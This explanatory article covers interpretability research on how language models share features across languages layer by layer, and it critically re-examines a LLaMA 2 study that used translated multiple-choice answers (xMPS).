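# Cross-Lingual Reasoning in Language Models: Which Layers Hold What Languages Share

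## What would it mean for languages to share features in a layer?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Most are trained on text in many languages, with far more English than anything else. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that English made up 89.7 per cent of the training text of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, and German 0.17 per cent. Even so, a model that can solve arithmetic word problems in English can often solve the same problems in German, or in languages that make up even less of the training text.

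One explanation is that the network converts different languages into a common internal form somewhere in its stack of processing steps, called layers, and does the work on that form. In *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) placed this form in the lower layers of LLaMA 2, based on a multiple-choice mathematics test in which only the correct option was in a language other than English. Many later studies point to the middle layers instead.

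*Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM), the usual benchmark for reasoning across languages. It contains 250 problems from GSM8K, an English collection of school word problems, and translations of each into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. Professional translators, all native speakers, translated the problems by hand and signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. The answers are in Arabic numerals in every language, so a grader can compare them directly. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 62 per cent of the problems in English. It solved 35 per cent in Swahili when it wrote out its steps in that language. Swahili made up 0.005 per cent of its training text.

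### A word problem on its way through a transformer

MGSM comes with a few solved examples, which go into the prompt before the test question. In one, a girl has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. Together they have 32 + 42 = 74, and after they eat 35, 74 − 35 = 39 are left. The French version begins "Léa avait 32 chocolats et sa sœur en avait 42."

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama 2). Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words from languages with little training text, especially those in another alphabet, are split into fragments. With PaLM's vocabulary, the solved examples average 95 tokens in English, 119 in French and 199 in Telugu. So the two versions of the chocolate problem enter the network as sequences of different lengths that share little except the numerals.

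Each token then selects a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2, from a learned table. This vector is the start of the *residual stream*: the vector kept for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. The network is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and each of its layers works in two steps. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the position of "42", for example, it can bring in information from "sœur", so that the vector there comes to carry whose chocolates these are. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Wendler and colleagues write the whole update as a sum:

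state after layer *j* = state after layer *j* − 1 + *f<sub>j</sub>*(states of this token and all earlier tokens after layer *j* − 1)

Here *f<sub>j</sub>* stands for the attention and feed-forward steps of layer *j*. Each layer adds to the vector without changing its number of dimensions, so researchers can compare vectors from different depths, copy them, or decode them. Llama 2 models have 32, 40 or 80 layers, so the same layer number falls at a different *relative depth* in each. Relative depth is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 has a relative depth of 0.5 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

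After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A model that solves the chocolate problem correctly gives most of the probability to the first token of "39" after the words "The answer is", and it should do the same after "La réponse est". The two runs start from different tokens but should predict the same one, and their internal states may resemble each other at some layer in between.

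### Scoring an answer, and reading a layer early

Many tests do not have the model write anything. They supply the possible answers and measure how probable the model makes each one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the answer tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead:

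log P(answer | question) = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, and their natural logarithms sum to about −1.02. Chen and colleagues score every option by this sum and count a question as solved when the correct option has the highest score, meaning the one nearest to zero.

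This score depends directly on the number of tokens. A sentence split into ten tokens, each with a probability of one half, scores −6.9, and the same sentence split into twenty tokens at one half each scores −13.9. A language that the tokenizer splits into more tokens can therefore be at a disadvantage, although the later tokens of a word are often easy to predict and lower the score only slightly. Some tests avoid this problem by scoring a single letter. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, give models reading-comprehension questions with options A to D and compare only the probabilities of the four letters, after checking that each letter is one token.

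*Early readout*, also known as the logit lens, applies the final step to the residual stream of an earlier layer to see which next token the model would predict there. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the technique in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The first layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right grammatical kind, and the predictions then improved until they settled on the final one, often well before the last layer.

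Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then the word "fleur", and used the technique to read out every layer. The last layer gave the correct translation, 花 ("flower"). Middle layers gave the English word "flower", though the prompt contained no English. The technique can also score a complete answer at any layer, by applying the final step to that layer at each answer token and adding up the log-probabilities.

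The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, which is least accurate for the early layers. Two refinements correct for this at each layer. The tuned lens learns a map that makes a layer's prediction match the final one. Wendler and colleagues rejected it because a map trained to produce the final Chinese word would erase the English stage they were looking for. The newer Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a small change at a given layer alters the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand texts. It recovers readable words at depths where the logit lens does not, but its output is also mostly noise in roughly the first third of layers in the Claude models studied.

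### Features and how researchers find them

A *feature* is a direction or unit in a layer's activations (the numbers a layer produces for a given text) that responds to an identifiable property of the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while it supplied the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness were active on "small", "petit" and "小" alike. Such features are *language-general*, meaning they respond to the same content in many languages. A *language-specific* feature responds mainly to text in one language, like another feature in the model that responded to an opening quotation mark in French text. Some features are intermediate, such as one that raised the probability of words for "large" in Romance languages and lowered it in other languages. Features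 therefore differ in how many languages share them and in which languages do.

Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features with a *sparse autoencoder* instead. This is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features out of many thousands. The encoder converts the activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, and training pushes the sum towards the original vector. In the autoencoders that Qian and Scherrer used, some hundreds of features are active at a time, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. Researchers can run an autoencoder on translations of one sentence and count the active features that the languages share. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts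 Across Diverse Languages* (2025) instead collected features tied to single languages, which identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for language identification. The reconstruction is never exact, and this kind of analysis misses whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

*Cross-lingual alignment* is the degree to which a model represents translations of the same text alike. *LinguaMap* (2026), for example, computes the cosine of the angle between the internal vectors for the same exam question in English and Arabic, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Lindsey and colleagues instead divide the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either. They compare the result with the figure for unrelated paragraphs, because any two texts have some features in common. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations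 in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) uses a looser measure, testing whether colours that lie close together in English also lie close together in French. All such distances can be the same in two languages even when their vectors sit in different regions of the space, so a model can do well on this measure and badly on the cosine.

Two internal states can be similar without the model using what they have in common. *Activation patching* tests for use by copying an internal state from one run of a model into another and observing how the output changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) runs Llama 2 on one prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. The experimenters copy the vector at the last token of the first run into the same place in the second,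 one layer at a time. When they copy it at any of layers 0 to 11, the model still produces the Chinese for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16, the output becomes "limone", Italian for "lemon". At the remaining layers, it becomes "libro", Italian for "book". So on this task, the output language enters that vector at an earlier layer than the concept does.

A patch can succeed even if the copied vector carries only a general signal such as "write in English". To check for this, Qian and Scherrer repeat each patch with a vector from an unrelated sentence. If that works equally well, the effect does not depend on the original sentence's content.

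### The weights of a layer and the state it produces

Saying that languages share a layer can mean that they share its weights or its state. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they are the same for every input. The state is the vector that the layer outputs for a particular text. Weights that serve only one language can produce a state common to all languages.

For example, in the French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the word "contraire" is split into several tokens. Lindsey and colleagues observed the model joining these tokens and then activating abstract features that respond in many languages. The machinery that recognises the pieces of "contraire" is presumably of little use for English text, but the features it activates are useful in any language. The reverse can also happen. An attention step that carries forward information about the current language may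 use the same weights for French and Thai but produce different states.

Some experiments, such as switching off neurons, give evidence about weights, while others, such as measuring cosine similarity between the vectors of translations, give evidence about states. Dumas and colleagues point out that studies of neurons measure the neurons' effects and do not examine the representations themselves. One experiment may therefore find many French-only neurons in a layer where another finds that French and English vectors have become similar, without the two results contradicting each other.

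### Two meanings of "early"

"Early" can mean the first layer or two, or more broadly the first third or half of the network. In the first layer or two, the residual stream holds little beyond the identity of the current token, so shared features would have to work much like a dictionary, mapping "chocolats" and "chocolates" to similar vectors almost regardless of context. By the end of the broader range, a 32-layer model has had ten or more rounds of attention to assemble words and phrases.

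Papers use "early" both for the first few layers and for the whole first half of a model. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained simple predictors to estimate how hard a problem is from the states of LLaMA-3.1-8B. On average, the predictors worked best at about layer 16 when applied to a language they weren't trained on, and at layer 30 when the language stayed the same. The paper describes the representation at layer 16 as early and "shallow", although layer 16 is halfway through the model's 32 layers. In the 80-layer Llama 2, "the early layers" could mean the first two layers or the first 40. Wendler and colleagues found that early readout from that model gave no recognisable answer in layers 1 to 40, mostly the English word in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word in the last ten.

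### Three candidate pictures

Languages might share the most features in the first layers and fewer in later ones, as the network prepares to write in one particular language. Chen and colleagues drew this conclusion from their test. Loyola and colleagues also found that agreement between languages was highest in the early layers, for descriptions of colours.

Sharing might instead be greatest in the middle layers. The lowest layers would then convert each language into common features, and the highest would convert those features back into words. Lindsey and colleagues' feature counts support this, as do the cosine similarities in *LinguaMap*, which rise sharply in the early layers, stay high through the middle and fall at the end. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025), which trained models on different mixtures of languages, also found nearly identical representations across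 languages, with language-specific decoding in the later layers.

The answer may also differ by model. *LinguaMap* found an English bias through the early and middle layers of Qwen, a Chinese model family, and none in Bloom, whose layers were more language-specific. The vocabulary alone can shift the result. In *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), English and German first reached a high alignment score at layer 13 when the vocabulary came from text in 419 languages, and at layer 10 when it came from two. The difference between models may be smaller, with the same steps happening in the same order but at different layers. Qian and Scherrer report this pattern for translation. In three models of different design, a default towards English appeared first, then the content, then the final choice of language.

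## What did the test with translated answers find?

The idea that languages share most in the lowest layers comes from a study by Chen and colleagues, who tested whether larger LLaMA 2 models, and deeper layers within one model, do better at arithmetic, word problems, logic and factual recall. They used the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. Most of the study is in English, but near the end they translated the correct answers to the word problems into Chinese, French, Spanish or Thai. Scores that had risen or held steady with depth in English fell with depth in these languages.

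Chen and colleagues posted the paper on 7 December 2023 and revised it three times, most recently on 9 January 2024. Its online record lists no journal or conference. The last version still contains the cross-lingual test and the conclusion about the lower layers.

### Wrong answers from a model's own mistakes

The test is multiple choice, partly because the lower layers of LLaMA 2 tend to repeat words when used to generate text. The wrong options had to be hard to spot, so Chen and colleagues took them from a model's mistakes. They trained the 13B model further on GSM8K, the English dataset MGSM is based on, and sampled 100 of the model's solutions to each problem. Then they extracted every formula from each solution and checked the arithmetic.

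Some solutions were wrong only because of a calculation error, so redoing the arithmetic would give the correct answer. These became the wrong options in MPS-Cal (MPS stands for math problem solving), a set of 712 questions with about three options each. In one question, Peyton's three children each get a juice box five days a week for a 25-week school year. The correct option begins "Peyton needs" and multiplies 25 weeks by 5 days by 3 children to get 375. One wrong option leaves out those two words and sets up the same product, but gets 75. The other wrong option gets 105.

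Other solutions reached a wrong conclusion even though every formula was correct. These went into MPS-Rea, which has 1,000 questions with an average of 4.9 options each. In one question, 12 monkeys share ten piles of bananas. Six piles have 9 hands of 14 bananas, and the other four have 12 hands of 9. The correct option adds 756 and 432 to get 1,188, then divides by 12 to get 99 bananas each. A wrong option counts six remaining piles instead of four and gets 648 for them, but then adds 720 and arrives at 123. Each formula is correct on its own, including 756 + 720 = 1,476, so a reader has to follow the story from line to line to notice the mistake.

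To make the cross-lingual versions, xMPS-Cal and xMPS-Rea, Chen and colleagues translated the correct option and left the question and the wrong options in English. In French, for example, the juice-box question has a French answer ending in 375 juice boxes and two English answers with 75 and 105. They considered this mixture an advantage because a model would have to reason across languages as well as recognise them. They do not say who or what translated the answers.

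In MGSM, the question is in the language being tested and the answer is a number, so a low score in Thai can mean that the model misunderstood the question. In xMPS, the question is always in English, and a low score in Thai means that the model assigned a lower probability to the Thai solution than to an English one with a mistake.

### Scoring one question at every layer

Each prompt starts with an instruction to answer step by step, followed by four solved example problems about starfish arms, slices of cookie pie, downloads and golf balls. In the last example, Michael has 58 golf balls and loses 23 and then 2 more, so the solution calculates 58 − 23 = 35 and then 35 − 2 = 33. LLaMA 2 gave unstable results without such examples. The examples are in English even in the cross-lingual test, because Chen and colleagues had found in earlier work that English examples help models with problems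 in other languages, so the correct option is the only text in the input that is not in English.

The prompt gives the examples, then the question about Peyton, the marker "A:" and one of the three options. The experimenters score each option separately by its summed log-probability, so no two options appear in the same prompt.

For this rule, the experimenters cite *DoLa*, by Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), which introduces a method for reducing factual errors by contrasting the predictions of late and early layers. With early readout, the same scoring works at every layer. Across the three models, this gives 152 separate results on the juice-box question in each language. Within each model, only the layer that the experimenters read changes.

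Some tokens in an option become predictable at earlier layers than others. Chuang and colleagues followed the readout through the 32 layers of an earlier LLaMA model as it answered a question about the first Nigerian Nobel laureate. The prediction settled in the middle layers for function words and words copied from the question, but was still changing in the last few layers for the name and the year. In the juice-box options, the numbers 25, 5 and 3 come from the question, but 375 has to be calculated, so the lower layers would have little basis for choosing 375 over 75.

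### English scores by depth

Chen and colleagues give the English scores for every layer. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model solved at selected depths.

| Model | MPS-Cal, layer 1 | MPS-Cal, best layer | MPS-Cal, last layer | MPS-Rea, layer 1 | MPS-Rea, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.4 | 30.3 (layer 31) | 28.7 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| 13B | 8.6 | 31.2 (layer 39) | 30.8 | 44.9 | 46.6 |
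| 70B | 8.0 | 50.1 (layer 78) | 48.2 | 44.7 | 51.9 |

MPS-Cal scores rise strongly with depth, but the lower layers score below chance. The first layer solves about 60 of the 712 questions, while random guessing among the three options would solve a third. One reason the lower layers regularly give a wrong option the highest probability may be that a LLaMA 2 model wrote the wrong options, and a close relative of that model is likely to assign such text a high probability. Length may matter too. In the juice-box question, the correct option has two extra words before the calculation begins, which lower its probability. Even at their best layers, the 7B and 13B models solve less than a third of the questions. The 70B model passes that level at layer 68.

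The late rise matches the results for bare arithmetic. On calculations with five- and six-digit numbers, the lower layers of all three models got almost nothing right, and accuracy jumped in the upper layers. The best layers were often a little before the last, as in the 7B model, where layers 28 and 29 did better than layer 32.

English reasoning scores rise with depth on MPS-Cal, but less clearly on MPS-Rea. In the 7B model, the MPS-Rea score is already 44.8 per cent at the first layer, whereas guessing would score about 20 per cent, or somewhat more because the number of options varies. The score hardly changes until layer 15. It reaches 52.1 per cent at layer 26, drops to 42.2 at layer 31, below its level at layer 1, and ends at 47.0. In the 13B model, the last layer solves only 17 more questions out of 1,000 than the first.

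Chen and colleagues suggest that the 7B model gained little because its training included too little mathematical text or because the test was too hard for a model of its size. The number of steps in a problem affected scores much more than layer depth did. At the last layer, the 7B model solved 79.5 per cent of one-step problems and 29.0 per cent of seven-step problems. The 70B model scored almost the same as the 7B model on one-step and seven-step problems but higher on those in between, mostly those with three to six steps. Easy problems probably also produced fewer distinct wrong solutions and therefore had fewer answer options, which would raise their scores regardless of the model's ability.

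From these results, and from tests of logic and truthfulness, Chen and colleagues concluded that LLaMA 2 has reasoning ability in all of its layers, including the lowest. The logic test only weakly supports this. It has 500 questions from graduate admissions tests, each with four options, so guessing would get 25 per cent right. The 7B model got 14.4 per cent right at its first layer and never more than 21.4 per cent at any layer. The first-layer score of 44.8 per cent on MPS-Rea is more likely to come from some surface difference between the options than from doing the division, because a single layer can do little more than look up each token and mix in information from earlier tokens once.

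They also concluded that the lower layers of all three sizes have similar abilities, but one of the published tables seems to contain a mistake. The 13B and 70B models' factual recall scores are identical to two decimal places at each of the first 29 layers. At layer 30, the 13B score jumps from 21.08 to 50.16. Two different networks are unlikely to produce this, so someone probably copied part of one model's row into the other's. The rows for the word problems do not have this fault.

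### Scores on the translated answers

Chen and colleagues published the cross-lingual results as curves without a table, so only the curves' shapes and the paper's description of them are available. In the lower layers, the models did about as well with French and Spanish answers as with English ones, and worst with Thai. Scores fell as the layers got deeper, most sharply in the 13B model. They recovered slightly near the top, but the last layer still did worse than the lower ones.

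The 7B and 13B models had similar scores overall. The 70B model scored higher than both, and its scores fell much less in the upper layers. The pattern was similar on xMPS-Cal, where the contrast with English was greatest because the English scores on the same questions more than tripled between the first layer and the last. On xMPS-Rea, the scores for translated answers fell while the English scores stayed nearly flat over much of the network.

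Chen and colleagues think French, Spanish and English probably match in the lower layers because they have roots in the Latin language family and because the training text included French and Spanish. English is a Germanic language, though it took much of its vocabulary from French and Latin and uses the same alphabet. The amount of training text explains less than it seems to, because Llama 2's training text contained about as much Chinese as Spanish (0.13 per cent each, with 0.16 per cent French), according to Meta's figures as reproduced in *MEXA* (2024).

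### From the scores to the lower layers

Chen and colleagues used the English results to interpret the translated ones. They argued that if a model can reason about mathematics at every depth, xMPS scores must fall because the deeper layers lose the ability to interpret answers in other languages, not because they lose mathematics. Since the scores are highest in the lower layers, they concluded that the model keeps its multilingual ability there.

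The paper credits the lower layers with multilingual ability, but with varying confidence. The discussion of the results says it "appears" that these layers are mainly responsible for retaining multilingual abilities. The introduction says the results indicate that the earlier layers preserve "general multilingual features", and the abstract lists multilingual ability among the lower layers' strengths without qualification. The argument depends on its first premise, that reasoning is present in all layers, and the English scores in the lowest layers are weak evidence for it. The argument also omits the possibility that deeper layers come to favour English text after an English prompt. That preference alone would lower the score, because the translated option is always the correct one.

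Chen and colleagues also plotted the models' internal vectors for the different languages at the first and last layers. They used t-SNE, a method that maps vectors with thousands of dimensions to points on a flat page while keeping nearby points close together. At the last layer, the languages form clearly separate groups. At the first, English, French and Spanish almost merge, while Chinese stands apart. The researchers took the overlap as a sign that the lower layers hold features independent of language, and attributed the position of Chinese to a lack of Chinese training text.

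That explanation has the same problem as before, because Spanish had no larger share than Chinese yet does not stand apart. The writing system is a more likely explanation. First-layer vectors mostly reflect token identity, and English, French and Spanish solutions to the same problem have many tokens in common, including letters, word fragments and shared Latin vocabulary, while Chinese solutions share little with them besides numerals. This overlap would appear even if the model had not yet connected "enfants" with "children". Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable, so the plots cannot show how much closer the languages are at the first layer than at the last.

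Martins and Dunn (2026) later measured the separation directly in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*. They averaged the vectors of many sentences in each language and checked which average each sentence was closest to. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from the same family, Spanish, French and Portuguese formed separate clusters at every layer. At the first layer, 99 per cent of the sentences were closest to the average of their own language. The result comes from a different model, and a first layer can carry both shared content and a clear mark of the language. But languages that seem to merge on a two-dimensional plot may still be easy to tell apart in the full space.

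Because the decline was much weaker in the 70B model, Chen and colleagues suggested that making a model larger, or giving it more layers, could improve its multilingual ability. But the decline was steeper in the 13B model than in the 7B model, so it did not consistently weaken with size. The 70B model also has both wider layers and more of them than the other two, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

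The researchers did not explain why the second-to-last layer did much better than the last on the translated answers. For English arithmetic, where the best layer was also a little before the end, they guessed that the models had seen too little text of that kind in training, but said they had no direct way to prove it. They also could not say why all three models began to improve markedly from about the middle of the network.

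## Does that result show that multilingual ability sits in the lower layers?

Chen and colleagues' conclusion depends on the lower layers doing mathematics. If those layers cannot reason, their higher scores on translated answers have some other cause, and the fall in scores with depth may too.

The objections below about chance scores, answer length and shared numerals are inferences from the paper's own tables and examples. The objections about early readout and the language of the options rest on other researchers' experiments, most of which used different models or tests.

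### First-layer scores and chance

Random guessing on MPS-Cal would get about 237 of the 712 questions right, with a standard deviation of about 13, so it would almost never get fewer than 200. The first layer of the 7B model gets 60 right. On MPS-Rea, guessing would get roughly 200 of the 1,000 questions right, and the first layer gets 448.

These scores are far above chance on MPS-Rea and far below it on MPS-Cal, which is hard to explain as reasoning. Both sets come from the same collection of word problems, so a layer that could follow the story in MPS-Rea should not do much worse than random guessing on MPS-Cal.

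The three models' first-layer scores are also nearly identical, differing by no more than 0.2 percentage points on MPS-Rea and 0.6 on MPS-Cal and the logic test, although the models differ in almost everything else. In the 70B model, the MPS-Rea score barely changes over the first 28 layers. It stays between 44.2 and 45.0 per cent, a range of eight questions, even though each of those layers moves information between tokens and adds to every vector.

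The three models differ in their weights and vector widths, but they share a vocabulary, so each option splits into the same tokens in all of them. A rule that depended only on those tokens, such as choosing the shortest option, would give the same score in every model and at every layer that followed the rule. Equal totals do not prove that the models chose the same options. Checking that would require a list of each layer's choices, and the paper gives only the totals.

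### How length can decide between options

Summed log-probabilities penalise long options, and the penalty is largest where predictions are vaguest. Suppose a layer spreads its probability evenly over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Each token then has a probability of 1/32,000, whose natural logarithm is −10.4, so a 40-token option scores −415 and a 50-token option scores −519, regardless of their content. To score above −415, the longer option's tokens would each have to be about eight times as probable as they are under the even spread.

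Low layers may come close to spreading probability evenly, though real layers do not do so exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early readout often gives gibberish or high-entropy distributions there, with probability spread thinly over many tokens. *Multiple choice normalization*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group behind a widely used testing program, describes the same bias towards short options in complete models.

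Chen and colleagues mention no adjustment for length, but the scoring script in their released code would show whether they made one. The project's index entry, ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, lists the code as last updated in January 2024.

In the juice-box question, a rule that favours short options would choose the wrong answer that lacks the words "Peyton needs", which is consistent with the first layer failing on most of MPS-Cal. The published MPS-Rea example, the question about the monkeys, fits this explanation less well, because its shortest option is also wrong. That option skips working out that four piles remain. For length alone to explain the 44.8 per cent, the correct option would have to be the shortest in nearly half of the questions. That is possible, because confused solutions often contain extra steps, but the paper does not report the lengths.

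Option length may also explain some of the improvement with depth in English. As predictions improve, the loss per token falls. If the average falls from 10.4 to 1, ten extra tokens add 10 to an option's total loss instead of 104, and the option's content begins to matter. On MPS-Cal, this weaker length penalty could raise the score towards chance without the model doing any arithmetic, and the 7B and 13B models never score above chance.

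The 7B model can nevertheless do this kind of arithmetic. In the separate calculation test, its last layer chose the right result for 55.5 per cent of problems with two operations on one- and two-digit whole numbers, such as 25 × 5 × 3, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. The options in that test are all bare numbers of similar length. On MPS-Cal, the same layer scored below chance. The format of the MPS-Cal options and the use of a LLaMA 2 model's own mistakes as the wrong ones therefore seem to lower the score.

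For the translated answers, a length rule predicts roughly the order that Chen and colleagues found in the lower layers, with French and Spanish near English and Thai last. Thai takes many more tokens than English for the same content. The match is not perfect, because French and Spanish usually take more tokens than English too, so the rule should place them somewhat further behind English. Numbers and symbols make up much of each answer, which may have kept the lengths close.

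Length cannot explain why the scores then fall. Its effect should weaken with depth, and the translated answers should gain from that.

### What a low layer's readout measures

The scores at every layer below the last depend on early readout. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe what the method leaves out. A model's output comes from the state at some layer plus everything that later layers add to it:

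output = unembed(state after layer *j* + all later updates)

Early readout sets the later layers' updates to zero. This causes little error near the top, where few updates remain. Lower down, the layers still to come may add a large vector that is nearly the same for every text, and the final step may depend on it. Differences between the layers' coordinates add to the error.

Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting bias by averaging a layer's predictions over many texts and comparing the average with that of the last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of the smallest and largest models they compared from another family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token just read. Chen and colleagues saw LLaMA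 2's lower layers repeat words, which may be the same effect. A readout of this kind gives repetitive options higher scores, whether or not they are right.

The tuned lens corrects for these problems by multiplying each layer's state by a learned matrix *A<sub>j</sub>* and adding a learned vector *b<sub>j</sub>* before the usual final step:

tuned readout = unembed(*A<sub>j</sub>* × state after layer *j* + *b<sub>j</sub>*)

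*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two methods on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. After the first layer, the plain readout predicted the next token correctly 3.0 per cent of the time and the tuned lens 9.0 per cent. Both reached 39.0 per cent at the last layer. The plain readout therefore missed most of what the first layer held, though even the tuned lens found little there.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to examine early-layer predictions in four models, including Llama 2 7B. These predictions were mostly very common tokens, which are the best guesses available when there is little context to work from. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions at the first layer and 33 per cent at the last, and later layers overturned about 80 per cent of those early guesses.

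In early layers, the plain readout gave frequent tokens far too little probability and ranked rare tokens highest. An option may therefore score lower at these layers if it contains more common words.

Gupta and colleagues also tracked models' predictions across layers on multiple-choice tests whose answers were a letter or a single word. The permitted answers rose to the top of the predictions in the first half of the layers, and the models chose among them in the second half. To check this without the tuned lens, they copied a state from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a run with the answers A to D. The model still produced a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but produced "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a later one. If LLaMA 2 processes full-sentence options in a similar way, it does not compare the solutions in the lower layers.

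However, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that replacing the plain readout with a tuned lens made no significant difference. That comparison used 100 yes-or-no questions with one-token labels, so length could not vary and any bias towards particular tokens involved only a few of them. Such biases have many more chances to add up over a fifty-token solution.

### A preference for English options

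*Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation for the fall with depth. The researchers took MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and translated different parts of each question into French, German, Spanish or Italian. They tested 15 models on the resulting versions, including Llama 2 7B and 13B.

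Translating only the correct option, as in xMPS, gave the lowest accuracy of all the versions. Translating one wrong option instead gave higher accuracy than the all-English exam. If the models had simply failed to understand the translated option, putting a wrong one in French should not have raised their accuracy. Chua and colleagues concluded that models tend to avoid a non-English option even when it is correct, a tendency called *option-language bias*.

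A third version supports the same conclusion. The models did better when the question was in English and all four options were in another language than when only the correct option was in that language. If they had trouble reading the other language, they should have done worse when more of the text was in it.

The models in the MMLU experiments were given all the options together and chose a letter, so they could compare the options' languages, and an option's length did not directly affect its score. In xMPS, the model is never given two options at once, but an option's language can still affect its score. The test scores the option's words as a continuation of an English question and four English examples, and a French word is improbable after so much English.

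Suppose the model gives a switch to French a probability of one in a thousand. The switch lowers the French option's log-probability by 6.9, though the remaining French words may be as easy to predict as English ones. Suppose also that the model is good at the arithmetic and gives 375 a probability of 0.9 and the wrong number 0.02. The correct answer gains only 3.8 from this, so the wrong English option scores 3.1 higher, even though the model handles both the French and the multiplication well.

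Such a preference would produce a fall with depth if it grew from layer to layer. In the lowest layers, the readout barely distinguishes likely from unlikely words, so a French option is penalized little for being French. As the predictions sharpen in higher layers, they concentrate on English words, and the penalty grows. The fall would therefore appear even if the model's knowledge of French were equally good at every depth.

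Qian and Scherrer observed an English preference that changes in this way. While one of their models translated from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, they added up the probability that early readout gave to English function words, such as articles and prepositions. The total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The xMPS scores move in the opposite direction, falling with depth and recovering a little near the top. The recovery may be so slight because the xMPS prompt, unlike the Nynorsk prompt, contains no instruction to use another language.

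In the same run, the total probability of Latin-alphabet tokens rose from about 0.50 at layer 15 to 0.94 at layer 19. A rise like this would further disadvantage Thai and Chinese options, but not French and Spanish ones.

The English examples in the prompt probably add to the effect. Chua and colleagues tested a version of MMLU in which the question and each option were in randomly assigned languages. GPT-4 got 73.6 per cent right with five solved examples in English, and 77.7 per cent with five in the same mixture of languages as the test. Llama 2 7B rose from 35.2 to 36.9 per cent. Adding an instruction that the languages might differ did not help any of the four open models they tried it on.

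Later layers can also do worse than earlier ones because of the prompt's contents. Following an earlier study, Belrose and colleagues gave three models solved examples with wrong answers. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance at the last layer, presumably because the later layers had picked up the pattern in the faulty examples. The fall therefore does not show that the ability to do the task was stored in the early layers.

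### Shared numerals and the t-SNE plots

The juice-box question gives an idea of how much of the overlap between English, French and Spanish in the first-layer plots could come from shared tokens. Of the fourteen words, numbers and symbols in its correct answer, eight are the same in French: the name Peyton, the numbers 25, 5, 3 and 375, two multiplication signs and an equals sign.

The paper does not explain how the researchers turned a solution's many token vectors into one point on the plot. If they averaged the vectors, more than half of the average came from material common to both versions. The numbers also differ from problem to problem, so a French solution about 756 bananas would lie closer to its English counterpart than to a French solution about golf balls.

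The distances on the plots are unreliable because t-SNE positions points by how likely they are to be neighbours. It calculates this likelihood for every pair of points in the full space, using a wider neighbourhood where points are sparse, then arranges the points on the page to match the likelihoods as closely as possible. Because the neighbourhood width varies, tight and loose groups can come out the same size. The gap between two distant groups has little effect on the fit, because their members don't count as neighbours however wide the gap is.

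We should expect the separation at the last layer in any model that can write in several languages, because the state there has to favour a particular next token, and in a French solution that token is usually French. Shared content may still be present. Chua and colleagues took 1,000 English passages, replaced about one word in six with its translation into one of four other languages, and averaged the last layer's vectors over each passage. They then compared the averages by cosine similarity in the full space. Passages with translated words were closer to the originals than passages with the same proportion of random tokens. So even at the last layer, these models represent a translation differently from a random word.

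### What supports the original reading

Constant biases cannot explain a score that changes with depth, so something about how LLaMA 2 handles non-English answers does change between the lower and upper layers. Chen and colleagues found this change in three models and on both sets of questions. One could also argue that they were describing a preference for English, because a layer at which a wrong English solution outscores a correct French one is less neutral between languages than a layer at which the two score equally well.

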